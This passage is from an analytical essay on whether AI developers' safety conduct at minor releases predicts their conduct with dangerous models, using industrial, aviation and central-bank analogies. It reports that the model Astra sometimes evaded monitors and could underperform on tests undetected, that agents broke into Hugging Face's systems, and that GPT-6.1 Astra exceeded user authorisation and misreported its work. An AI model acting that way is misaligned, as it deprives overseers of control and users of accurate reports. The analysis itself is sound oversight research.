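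These examples show that someone can build a clean record in order to cheat later, but they don't show how often this happens. Most sellers with good ratings do send the goods. A careful buyer can also learn more from the record by ignoring the phone cases and checking how the seller handled earlier laptop sales.

### The refinery with the best injury rate

A good record misled people at BP's Texas City refinery, although nobody there was trying to build a false reputation. On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The control system indicated a depth of about 8 feet when the real depth was 158. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest*, published twenty years later, says all the deaths occurred in or around contractors' trailers that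 BP had placed as little as 121 feet from the unit.

Refineries distinguish personal safety, which concerns accidents such as falls and car crashes, from process safety, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions. BP asked the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, to examine how it managed both at its five American refineries. The panel found that BP had a fairly effective system for personal safety and had greatly reduced injuries. But managers had taken the falling injury rate as a sign that process safety was acceptable too, which gave them false confidence.

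According to the Chemical Safety Board's investigation, the refinery's managers told a senior BP executive in July 2004 that they had achieved their "best ever" injury rate, even though leaks and spills were increasing, from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The refinery ranked 79th out of 82 in the country for keeping its equipment available. Workers told consultants that managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about catastrophe. Eight days before the explosion, the refinery's own safety plan included a warning that someone would probably be killed there within 12 to 18 months.

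BP's executives had considered stepping in at Texas City. They decided against it because the injury rate had improved.

Federal workplace inspectors also relied on injury rates. The Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* quotes an investigator as saying that they concentrated on sites where those rates were high. They had carried out only one planned inspection of process safety at Texas City, in 1998, despite a series of fatal accidents. So a good record on minor hazards failed to predict the major one and also turned attention away from the refinery while the danger was growing.

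### The accident triangle

BP's managers were following a widespread belief about accidents. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, estimated that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Safety managers drew this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many concluded that large and small accidents had the same causes, so a company that reduced small accidents would also prevent large ones.

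Critics such as Fred Manuele, a safety engineer, have objected that nobody can check Heinrich's ratio because his files no longer exist. Manuele also pointed to American insurance data in which minor injuries had fallen much faster than serious ones, which shouldn't happen if both had the same causes.

An accurate ratio can also mislead. Suppose a refinery has 300 minor incidents a year, of which 290 are falls and car accidents and 10 are small gas leaks. If managers halve the falls and car accidents while the leaks double, the total drops from 300 to 165. The refinery can report 45% fewer incidents even though the danger of an explosion has risen.

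The triangle works better within a single kind of hazard. Heinrich meant his ratio to describe accidents of the same kind, and a small leak can have the same causes as a large one, such as a corroded pipe or a faulty gauge. The unit that exploded at Texas City had a long history of chemical releases and fires. The minor failures that foreshadowed the disaster were leaks and broken instruments, not minor injuries to workers.

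The same distinction applies to release gates. Always publishing documents on time shows that a developer can publish reliably, but it is little evidence that the developer would act on an alarming test result.

### What practice builds and what it wears away

Routinely following safety procedures leaves a company with trained staff and working tests, and it can also change how its people behave. Staff build up past results to compare new ones with, and managers get used to waiting for test results. Someone who has stopped ten small launches and kept their job will find it easier to stop a large one.

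The airline audits give some support to this. On 4% of the flights in Klinect's archive, the aircraft was unstable during its final approach, for example because it was too fast or too far off the correct path. Pilots can always break off an approach and try again, but they did so in only 3% of these cases. Some airlines had unstable approaches on fewer than 1% of flights. They typically required the aircraft to be stable earlier, so that the crew had more time to get the speed right, and talked to pilots afterwards about any approach that had gone wrong. But these airlines may have been more careful to begin with, so the audits don't show whether the practices themselves lowered the rate.

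Staff can become less diligent about safety work when managers stop rewarding it. At the Texas City refinery, staff completed 95% of the tasks arising from process safety reviews in 2002. Managers removed the completion rate from the bonus formula in 2003, and in 2004 the rate was 79%.

An organisation can also learn to accept danger. Of the unstable approaches that the LOSA observers saw, 87% ended in an uneventful landing, so nearly every pilot who continued learned that continuing was fine. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because hot gas escaped past the rubber rings meant to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had found damage to a ring as early as 1981, after the second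 shuttle flight, although the design allowed for none. They studied the damage and judged the risk acceptable, and each time the shuttle returned safely, further damage seemed more normal.

Vaughan found that NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules. They had repeatedly taken the damaged rings through the official reviews, and reviewers had approved them. On the evening before the launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA's managers challenged the advice, and the company's own managers overruled their engineers. By then NASA had years of practice at holding reviews, but much of that practice had been in finding reasons to approve.

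A perfect record of completed reviews can hide a falling standard. The record is more reassuring if staff fixed the fault behind a bad result than if they redefined the fault as acceptable.

Shortcuts become normal in small groups too. *Locked into error*, in Flight Safety Australia, reports that investigators of the Bedford crash traced the pilots' complacency to years of flying the same aircraft almost exclusively with each other. The crash killed seven people, but other crews barely changed their habits. According to NBAA, the share of takeoffs with no control check fell from 2.8% before the crash to about 1.5% after it, but was back to 2% by the end of 2015. The overall share with a missing or incomplete check was 17.7% before the final accident report and 17.6% in the three months after it.

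### Whether good conduct excuses bad

Some psychologists have argued that good conduct makes later lapses more likely, because people who have recently done something good feel entitled to do something worse. They call this moral licensing. In an experiment by Sachdeva and colleagues (2009), people who had written a flattering story about themselves gave an average of $1.07 to charity, while those who had written a neutral story gave $2.71. If companies behaved like this, managers who had followed safety procedures in a hundred low-stakes releases might feel entitled to an exception.

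The evidence that people behave worse after doing something good is weak. Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg combined 91 studies in 2015 and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. At that size, a person who has just done something good will behave worse than a person who hasn't about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. When Kuper and Bott (2019) corrected for this, one method reduced the estimate to 0.18 and another to roughly zero. Blanken and colleagues had also tried three times to reproduce results from Sachdeva's experiments, without success.

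Moral licensing, in which doing a good deed makes people more willing to misbehave afterward, might not carry over to companies even if the effect is real. The experiments mostly measure what one person does minutes after a good deed, while a company's release decisions take months and involve many people. Moral licensing is a reason to watch for managers who cite their past record when they ask for an exception, but it is too uncertain to be a reason to discount a clean record in general.

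### The same people, procedure and pressure

In these cases, low-stakes conduct predicted high-stakes conduct well when the same people later followed the same procedure under similar pressure, and less well when the people, the procedure or the pressure changed. This explains some of the apparent disagreement among the cases.

| Case | People | Procedure | Pressure | Was earlier conduct a good guide? |
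|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots at Bedford | Same | Same | Same | Yes, almost perfect |
| Beijing groups, gradual increase | Same | Same | Slightly higher at each step | Yes, over 90% of successful groups kept succeeding |
| Beijing groups, sudden jump | Same | Same | Much higher | Poor, under half kept succeeding |
| Beijing participants in new groups | Partners changed | Same | Same | Only for one period |
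| Sellers who move from cheap to expensive goods | Same | Same | Much higher | Not for those who planned to cheat |
| Texas City | Mostly the same | Different | Different | No, it misled managers and inspectors |

Half a dozen cases are too few to establish a general rule, and famous disasters are not a representative sample of how organisations behave. But the pattern fits the reputation models.

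Pressure is the hardest of the three for outsiders to match. They can find out whether the same executives approve small and large releases, and whether staff run the same tests on both. But a dishonest seller uses the same website to sell the phone case and the laptop, and only the gain from cheating changes. That is another reason to give most weight to the releases an AI developer was most eager to launch, even if those are few.

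## What AI developers have done at minor and at dangerous releases

In 2025 OpenAI, Google and xAI each skipped a safety document, published it late or missed their own standard for a model they presented as minor, unfinished or low-risk. OpenAI and Anthropic have held back models that looked dangerous. What outsiders can learn from each case depends on what the developer's rules required at the time and how much it lost by complying.

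### Three lapses in 2025

On April 14, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a family of models especially good at programming, without a system card. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), a spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get its own card. OpenAI brought the model to ChatGPT the next month. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*, the company's head of safety systems said then that the model's safety considerations were substantial but different from those of a frontier model. OpenAI also opened a web page, the Safety Evaluations Hub, to publish internal test results more often.

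It isn't clear that OpenAI broke a rule by releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card. The day after the release, OpenAI published the version of its Preparedness Framework that was still in force when it tested Astra. In it, OpenAI promises to publish test results for "major deployments", and its Safety Advisory Group settles any doubt about whether the framework covers a model. If GPT-4.1 was neither a frontier model nor a major deployment, leaving out the card was consistent with the framework. But OpenAI decides what counts as a frontier model, and GPT-4.1 beat some of its existing models on certain tests. It would be unfair to count the release as a broken promise, but it does show that OpenAI would drop a customary safety document when its own classification allowed it to.

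Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental and that documentation would follow when the model became generally available. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was Google's most capable model at the time, and the public was already using it. The release was minor only in that Google had labelled it unfinished, and that label had no bearing on how much harm the model could do.

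xAI's breach was the clearest because xAI had set itself a numerical limit. Its risk management framework of August 2025, as quoted in the forum post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, allowed deployment only if a model was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The test compares a model's answers when asked neutrally with its answers under pressure to lie. About a week after publishing this limit, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a fast, cheap programming model, with a reported dishonesty rate of 71.9%.

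xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) gives the company's reasons for considering the model low in risk. It had trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and the model was less capable than the company's flagship, Grok 4, in areas such as biology and hacking. xAI had also left out the tests for political bias, persuasion and sycophancy that it had run on Grok 4, although it acknowledged that people could use the new model for general conversation. These are sensible reasons for thinking that the model would do little harm. They don't explain why a model that failed the deployment condition could be deployed, since the condition as quoted has no exemption for weaker models.

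The forum post argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk. If so, breaking the limit endangered nobody, which makes the case more useful as evidence of xAI's attitude to its own rules. Complying might have required more training or a short delay, and xAI chose to release instead. In its favour, outsiders know about the breach because they could compare a published result with the limit, whereas a more calculating company would have dropped the test to avoid exposure.

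A month later xAI released Grok 4 Fast. Microsoft's catalogue page for the model, *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, lists a dishonesty rate of 47% when the model reasoned before answering and 63% when it didn't, so it exceeded the limit only when it didn't reason first. In its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), xAI again judged the overall risk to be low.

### Scores for promises to the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, published by Jennifer Wang and colleagues in August 2025, gives a broader measure of how well companies keep their word than three lapses that made the news. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight promises to the US government, such as testing models before release, reporting publicly on what the models can do and protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Wang and colleagues broke each promise down into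 specific actions and scored every company on whether it had publicly disclosed taking them.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. The companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven of the sixteen scoring zero. That promise is more relevant to catastrophe than most of the others, because someone who steals a dangerous model's weights can remove its safeguards.

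These scores measure disclosure, so a company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose this gets no credit for it. Companies also have a good reason not to describe their defences to potential thieves. Even so, the study suggests that a good overall score is weak evidence about any particular promise, and that outsiders know least about companies' conduct where the stakes are highest. OpenAI scored highest only four months after it released GPT-4.1 without a card, which is a reason not to judge a company by one omission. The study doesn't cover xAI, which hadn't signed.

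### Delays and restrictions before Astra

Anthropic was the first developer to apply the stronger safeguards in its framework to a commercial model. It released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with extra protection against theft of the model's weights and with filters to block requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. Its policy required these safeguards once a model crossed the relevant threshold. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 had crossed it, but applied the safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models.

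Anthropic did a little more than the minimum here. An opportunistic developer might have insisted that the evidence was inconclusive and released the model with ordinary safeguards. But Anthropic had prepared the stronger safeguards in advance, and it released the model on the day it announced them. It had to pay to build and run the filters, and it annoyed customers whose harmless requests they blocked, but losing a product would have been much worse.

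Two months later OpenAI postponed a model whose weights it intended to publish. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) reported that chief executive Sam Altman had delayed the launch, planned for the following week, to allow more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. Published weights can't be recalled because anyone can copy them, so OpenAI had good reason to check again. But this was the model's second postponement that summer, and outsiders couldn't tell how much of the delay was due to safety and how much to the model not being ready.

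Anthropic gave up more in April 2026, when it decided not to put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale because of the model's ability to hack. It offered the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic's policy did not require this restriction. Two months later the company released what Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) calls a safer version, and its head of product management described that launch as "deliberately more conservative". Anthropic went without general sales of the model for those two months, but the restriction also advertised how powerful the model was, and later demand may have made up for some of the lost sales.

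### Astra beside the rule

With Astra, OpenAI became the only developer so far to reach the highest level of its own framework. Its handling of Astra is therefore the best available test of a written promise about a dangerous model.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What its framework required |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, and paused work with Astra that didn't meet new security controls | A halt to further development until OpenAI had specified safeguards and security controls for a Critical model |
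| August 18 | Reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models, with the largest run still on hold | No set length for a halt |
| August 28 | Restarted the largest run under new security and safety requirements | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development |
| September 1 | Confirmed that Astra was Critical | An update to the framework, which OpenAI "expected" to make before it had any Critical model |
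| September 3 | Released Astra in phases, with limits on its most advanced hacking functions | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk in use, and publication of the test results |

OpenAI paused on a suspicion, earlier than a narrow reading of the rule required. It could have kept testing through August and paused only once it was certain. Its framework supports the earlier pause, since it calls for extreme caution with models that developers forecast will reach the Critical level as well as those that already have.

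Whether OpenAI halted enough work depends on when it specified the safeguards for a Critical model. On August 18 OpenAI wrote that it had defined stronger security requirements over the preceding weeks and begun to put them in place. It said that some Astra training already met them and that much other work remained paused. If the controls it had listed on August 7 count as a specification, it could continue the work that met them. If it was still working out the standard during August, the Astra training in the meantime broke the rule. Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI hasn't published a dated document defining the Critical standard.

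When Astra arrived, OpenAI was also still rewriting its framework, an update it had expected to make first. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that most of the framework dated from 2023. OpenAI had not promised the update, and models had improved quickly. But the delay still mattered, because the update was the natural place to specify the safeguards on which the halt depended.

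The reason for the two-week pause is also uncertain. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI denied the new safeguards were a direct reaction to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. On September 1, however, OpenAI said it had paused after the break-in to harden its training systems. If the break-in was the main cause, the pause shows how OpenAI responds to an embarrassing accident, but is weaker evidence that it will stop when a test result requires it and nothing has yet gone wrong.

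If a model with High or Critical capabilities turns out to be able to undermine safeguards, OpenAI's framework suggests requiring that the argument for the model's safety hold up despite that ability. Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors and could deliberately do badly in tests without being caught. OpenAI answered that this happened largely when testers had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules of its own accord. In one test built around the hardest tasks from the Hugging Face episode, the predecessor, without its usual safeguards, attacked the surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. This is a serious argument, but OpenAI wanted to release the model and also judged whether the argument was good enough.

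OpenAI did give something up. It wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it released Astra 27 days after its first warning. It also lost time against close competitors. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week of the launch. OpenAI released Astra to selected organisations first and to paying users within days.

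An opportunist might also have paused. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and another break-in would have been very damaging. With the numbers used earlier for costly gates, passing one gate raises the probability that a developer is committed from 0.30 to 0.46. If an opportunist under these pressures would have paused 80% of the time, the pause raises it only to 0.34.

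### The model OpenAI withdrew

On September 28, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the October launch of the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's new head of safety systems, said the new model was less lazy than Astra but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them accurately what it had done (Reuters, carried by Geo News as *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns*, 2026). Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) reports that the new model did worse than Astra in two evaluations, one on each of these points.

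In this case, unlike most of the others, a bad test result stopped a finished product. OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, and it had a developer conference coming up where it would normally show new products. *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the decision and OpenAI confirmed it afterwards, so it doesn't look staged to impress anyone.

The loss was probably smaller than it appears. Astra had been on sale for under a month, and OpenAI could go on selling it. The company had also released two smaller GPT-6 models the week before, Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Customers also dislike an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so a company that cared only about sales might have held the model back as a defective product. Andrea Baronchelli, a researcher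 quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail and found it odd that anyone would debate withholding it.

OpenAI's framework also sets no published pass mark for staying within authorisation. Its thresholds concern a model's capabilities, and it considers obedience only as one of several grounds on which the company may argue that a dangerous model is safe. Jain's "bar" stopped a launch, but outsiders don't know where it was, how far the model fell short, or whether OpenAI would have lowered it for a more valuable model. Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed the decision in the same collection and said there should be a way to determine how companies reach such decisions.

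### Anthropic's delay without a trigger

On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the first and largest stage of training moved from November to January. Amodei wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and Anthropic might extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. The company is also moving more than 100 people, some of them senior leaders, from building models to safety work. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial".

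No rule required Anthropic to delay training its latest model. In February it had dropped its pledge to pause, and in August it had argued that a pause was unnecessary as long as it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Amodei cited no threshold and said the decision was not due to a specific security incident or concern (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

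A delay of this kind shows that Anthropic will give something up for safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the delay, Amodei (2026) claims that the company has done so "at many points", losing revenue or part of its lead. Suppose again that outsiders think the largest loss a developer would accept for safety is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 200, and that it loses 60 by waiting six weeks. Once it has waited, the chance that it would accept a loss of 150 rises from 25% to 36%.

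But the delay doesn't test whether Anthropic keeps its rules, because starting training in November as planned would not have broken a promise. A rule is tested when its trigger arrives at a time the developer would not have chosen, whereas a company acting at its own discretion can slow down when it loses least by doing so. It can also decide when it has waited long enough. Anthropic has not published any results that its security or alignment work must achieve before training starts in January, so outsiders will have little to compare its decision with.

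*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for only eleven days, rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. A developer that expects such a reward has a reason to delay even if it isn't committed to safety. If an opportunist would choose an unrewarded delay half the time, such a delay raises the probability that the developer is committed from 0.30 to 0.46. If the prospect of a higher share price would lead an opportunist to delay 90% of the time, the probability rises only to 0.32.

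The delay should be judged by what Anthropic's leaders expected when they decided on it, and they may well have feared that the shares would fall. A single morning's price is also hard to interpret. Investors may have concluded that six weeks would do little damage to sales, or that a safer company is worth more, or they may have been reacting to something else. If they do value restraint, the delay is weaker evidence about Anthropic's character. Their preference would also give Anthropic a reason to keep its promises in future, but only if they would sell their shares after a breach, which the price on November 30 doesn't show.

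Anthropic had other things to gain. Several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with the company, more than 100 people had protested outside its offices on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. Amodei's essay also asks Congress for laws to slow the whole industry, and presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as evidence that it believes in such laws. If those steps help persuade legislators, Anthropic's rivals will have to slow down too, and Anthropic will have lost less ground than it seemed to.

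One of the steps is more like a rule. Amodei proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, and Anthropic will try waiting 14 days. That is about a sixth to a quarter of what he thinks may be needed. Barro and Gordon's model would predict this gap, since a developer acting alone can credibly promise only a weaker rule than the ideal. The 14-day wait has a definite length, so it would be clear if Anthropic broke it, which isn't true of the six-week delay.

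Events around the announcement make its motive harder to judge. Nolan reports that over the preceding weekend, people in the industry had exchanged rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Some experts dismissed the rumours as overblown. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had told the US government first.

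If Anthropic's leaders knew about these weaknesses when they postponed training, they had a specific reason to protect the next model against theft. The delay might then have been a response to a dangerous capability, which is closer to the promise outsiders care about. The government might also have influenced the delay, in which case outsiders can learn less from it about what Anthropic would do unprompted. If the discovery had nothing to do with the delay, Amodei's explanation stands. Outsiders can't yet tell which of these is true, so they should adjust their view of Anthropic less than they would if the delay had come at an uneventful time.

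### Comparing the two records

The comparison below omits Google because its only case, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was both a leading model and, according to Google, unfinished. The other developers have some kind of record for both minor and dangerous releases.

| Developer | Minor releases and routine steps | Leading or dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No system card for GPT-4.1 in 2025; published safety tests for smaller GPT-6 models in 2026 | Postponed an open-weight model in 2025; paused some training and limited Astra; withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra |
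| Anthropic | Finished one round of tests three days late, among other lapses it reported itself | Applied stronger safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution; restricted Mythos Preview; put off training by at least six weeks |
| xAI | Released Grok Code Fast 1 above its own dishonesty limit; Grok 4 Fast above it in one mode | Released Grok 4 without published safety tests; later published a detailed card for Grok 4.6 |

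xAI's record is the most consistent. It released its flagship, Grok 4, in July 2025 without publishing any safety testing, although Fortune (2025) points out that it had promised at the Seoul summit to be open about its models' capabilities and risks. It had published a card by late August, when it referred to one in describing Grok Code Fast 1. A year later its documentation had improved. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is long and detailed, and five days after publishing it the company issued a revision that openly corrected several results, including the one for MASK.

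OpenAI's record contradicts the strongest version of the claim, which is that a developer who makes exceptions for minor releases gives outsiders no reason to trust it with dangerous ones. Someone who stopped trusting OpenAI after GPT-4.1 would not have expected it to pause training in August 2026 or cancel a finished model in September. This one counterexample shows that conduct at minor releases doesn't always predict conduct at dangerous ones, but it can't show how strong the link is.

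Three developers are far too few to measure whether conduct at minor releases predicts conduct at dangerous ones. xAI comes last at both levels on any reasonable ranking, but if conduct at the two levels were unrelated, the same company would still come last at both a third of the time. The order of the other two depends on whether one gives more credit to OpenAI for acting under a written rule or to Anthropic for acting without one.

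The comparison is also hard to interpret because the size of the releases is mixed up with their dates. Most of the minor lapses happened in 2025 and most of the costly restraint in 2026. In between, models became much more dangerous, several companies' agents broke into other people's systems, state laws on safety frameworks came into force, and both OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to sell shares. OpenAI began to document its small releases more carefully in the same period that it held back large ones. Greater danger and closer scrutiny could explain both changes, even if neither kind of conduct predicts the other.

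The people also changed. Johannes Heidecke, who defended the GPT-4.1 decision as head of safety systems, had left OpenAI by August 2026, and his successor explained the decision on GPT-6.1. In other fields, earlier conduct predicted later conduct well when the same people followed the same procedure under similar pressure. Publishing a document about a programming model and stopping a training run had little in common in any of these respects, so outsiders should have inferred very little, good or bad, about Astra from GPT-4.1.

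The cases give a rough idea of how much delay these companies have been willing to accept. Astra's release came 27 days after the first warning, Mythos Preview stayed off general sale for about two months, and Anthropic has put off training for at least six weeks. In every case the developer could expect to have adequate safeguards, or a better model, before long. No developer has yet had to hold back its best model for a year, while a rival sold something similar, because nobody knew how to make it safe. Both the old promises to pause and OpenAI's rule about Critical models were meant to cover that situation, and the short delays so far are only limited evidence of what a developer would do in it.

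Outsiders also have an incomplete record of releases. Journalists report a missing system card or a cancelled launch, but not the dozens of updates that go through safety checks without trouble, so the lapses in the table can't be turned into a rate. The record is even less complete for dangerous releases, because a developer that saw an alarming result and released the model anyway would have every reason to keep quiet. The public might never have heard about GPT-6.1's results if a newspaper hadn't found out about them.

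## When exceptions damage credibility and when they do not

OpenAI and xAI both gave reasons for their lapses at minor releases, and the reasons had some basis, since GPT-4.1 and Grok Code Fast 1 were probably less dangerous than their makers' best models. Any sensible developer will sometimes depart from its rules, so outsiders need a way to tell departures that a trustworthy developer might make from those that suggest the developer would also break its promises about a dangerous model. Economists faced the same problem with central banks, because a rule that works well in ordinary years can do great damage in a war or a banking panic.

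### Exceptions with a price

Flood and Isard (1989), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, considered a central bank that follows a simple rule in normal times but may set it aside in exceptional ones, a provision economists call an escape clause. They showed that a rule with an escape clause can work better than either a rule without exceptions or complete discretion, as long as the bank loses something whenever it sets the rule aside.

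A hypothetical release gate shows why the developer must lose something when it makes an exception. Suppose the gate is worth 20 to the public on each release and costs the developer 5. One release in twenty repairs a serious fault in a product already in use, and waiting then costs the developer 100. If the developer must always wait, the average net benefit per release is 10.25. If it can skip the gate freely, it always does, because it bears the cost and gets none of the protection, and the net benefit is zero. If it loses 10 each time it skips, it waits on ordinary releases and skips only for urgent repairs, and the average rises to 13.75.

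A price of 10 won't stop the developer from releasing a dangerous model that is valuable enough. If the developer would lose 150 by waiting, it will pay the 10 and release the model, however much harm that may do. A price of 200 would prevent this, but it would also prevent the urgent repairs. Any price high enough to stop the dangerous exception will also stop the harmless one, because the developer loses more by waiting in the dangerous case. The clause therefore has to depend on something other than how much the developer would lose by waiting.

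*Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann, 1992) models a government that appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. The government can overrule the banker but incurs a penalty for doing so. In ordinary times it leaves the banker alone. When a large shock hits the economy, the banker gives way just enough to avoid being overruled, so the government never uses its power. An outsider who counted only the times the government overruled the banker would think the banker was completely independent. Similarly, a safety team that expects the chief executive to overrule it may soften its advice, and the company's record will then contain no exceptions.

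### Suspending a rule and restoring it

*The Gold Standard as a Rule* (Bordo and Kydland, 1995) interprets the classical gold standard as a rule with an escape clause. A government promised to exchange its currency for gold at a fixed price. In a major war it could suspend the promise and print money, on the understanding that it would later restore the old price. Britain suspended payments in gold in 1797, during its wars with revolutionary France, and resumed them at the old price in 1821. The United States suspended them at the start of its Civil War and resumed in 1879.

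Both countries had to let prices fall to return to the old rate, and falling prices hurt anyone in debt. Because lenders expected governments to return to the old rate, they were willing to lend during the war, when the government most needed the money. Anyone could also see when a war began and ended, so a government could not easily invent one or pretend that it was still going on.

During a banking panic in 1847, Britain made a smaller exception with explicit conditions. The government allowed the Bank of England to exceed its legal limit on banknotes if it charged borrowers at least 8% interest and handed over the extra profit. The panic eased before the Bank needed to exceed the limit.

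### When only the rule-maker can see the emergency

An AI developer's emergencies are rarely as visible as a war. *Monetary Policy Games and the Role of Private Information* (Canzoneri, 1985) examines this difficulty using a model of a central bank that sets policy from its own forecast, which the public can't see. If inflation turns out high, the bank can always blame an honest mistake in the forecast. One remedy is for the public to withdraw its trust for a while whenever inflation passes some limit, whatever the bank's explanation. This discourages cheating, but the public will sometimes punish a bank that did nothing wrong.

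Suppose a developer's rules include a clause that lets it skip a gate in an emergency, and that real emergencies affect 5% of releases. A committed developer uses the clause only in real emergencies, while an opportunist claims an emergency in 25% of releases. If outsiders can't check the claim, one use of the clause lowers their probability that the developer is committed from 0.30 to 0.08, even if the emergency was real. If they can confirm the emergency, the probability stays at 0.30, because either kind of developer would have used the clause. An honest developer therefore has reason to want a condition that others can check.

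### When strictness makes the next promise harder to keep

This doesn't mean that a developer should avoid exceptions regardless of the consequences. *Credibility of Policies Versus Credibility of Policymakers* (Drazen and Masson, 1994) begins with a colleague who announces that he will skip dinner to lose weight, and adds that he hasn't eaten for two days. The fast shows that he is serious, but it also makes skipping dinner harder. Similarly, if a government defends its currency with high interest rates and the resulting unemployment lasts, the next defence will be harder. Drazen and Masson found strong evidence in European interest rates that a policy's credibility depended on economic circumstances as well as on policymakers' intentions.

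Britain's return to the gold standard in 1925 is a plausible example. The government restored the pound's pre-war price in gold, as the rule required, but this made British exports too expensive abroad. Unemployment stayed high, and Britain left the standard for good in 1931.

Suppose outsiders think there is a 0.30 probability that an AI developer is committed, and that an opportunist would keep the next costly gate half the time. If a committed developer is certain to keep it, the promise has a credibility of 0.65. The developer then accepts a long delay, which raises the probability that it is committed to 0.46. But the delay also lets a rival catch up, so an opportunist would now keep the next gate only 10% of the time. Credibility falls to 0.51, even though outsiders are more confident that the developer is committed.

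A developer that delays a harmless model for months to satisfy the letter of a rule may therefore weaken its promise about a dangerous model. This argument applies only to sacrifices large enough to change the developer's position in the race, and most minor safety checks require far smaller ones.

### Five questions about an exception

These studies suggest five questions that outsiders can ask:

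1. Did the developer write the exception into its rules before it had a reason to use it?
2. Can people outside the company check that the condition for using it holds?
3. Did the developer disclose the exception promptly?
4. Did the exception cost the developer anything?
5. Did the developer go back to the original rule afterwards?

If a developer writes an exception before a model exists, it can't tailor the exception to that model. But it could also write a clause in advance permitting any exception it considers wise, so writing exceptions early is of little value unless they include a condition that others can check. Disclosure was hardly an issue with the gold standard, because everyone noticed when a bank stopped paying out gold. An AI developer can often keep an exception secret, so it gives up a real advantage by disclosing one.

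| Exception | Written beforehand | Condition others can check | Prompt disclosure | Cost to the developer | Return to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a model as "not frontier" | Only in general terms | No | Sometimes | None | No |
| Publishing a safety document late | Rarely | Yes, if the rule sets a date | The delay is visible | Little | Yes, on publication |
| Late or incomplete tests that Anthropic reported | No | Not from outside | Up to a year later | Some embarrassment | Partly |
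| Relaxing rules if a rival releases first | Yes | Partly | OpenAI promises it | None | No stated end |
| Anthropic's version 3 | Only a right to revise | No | Yes, in advance | Some trust | No |

### Narrow scope and late documents

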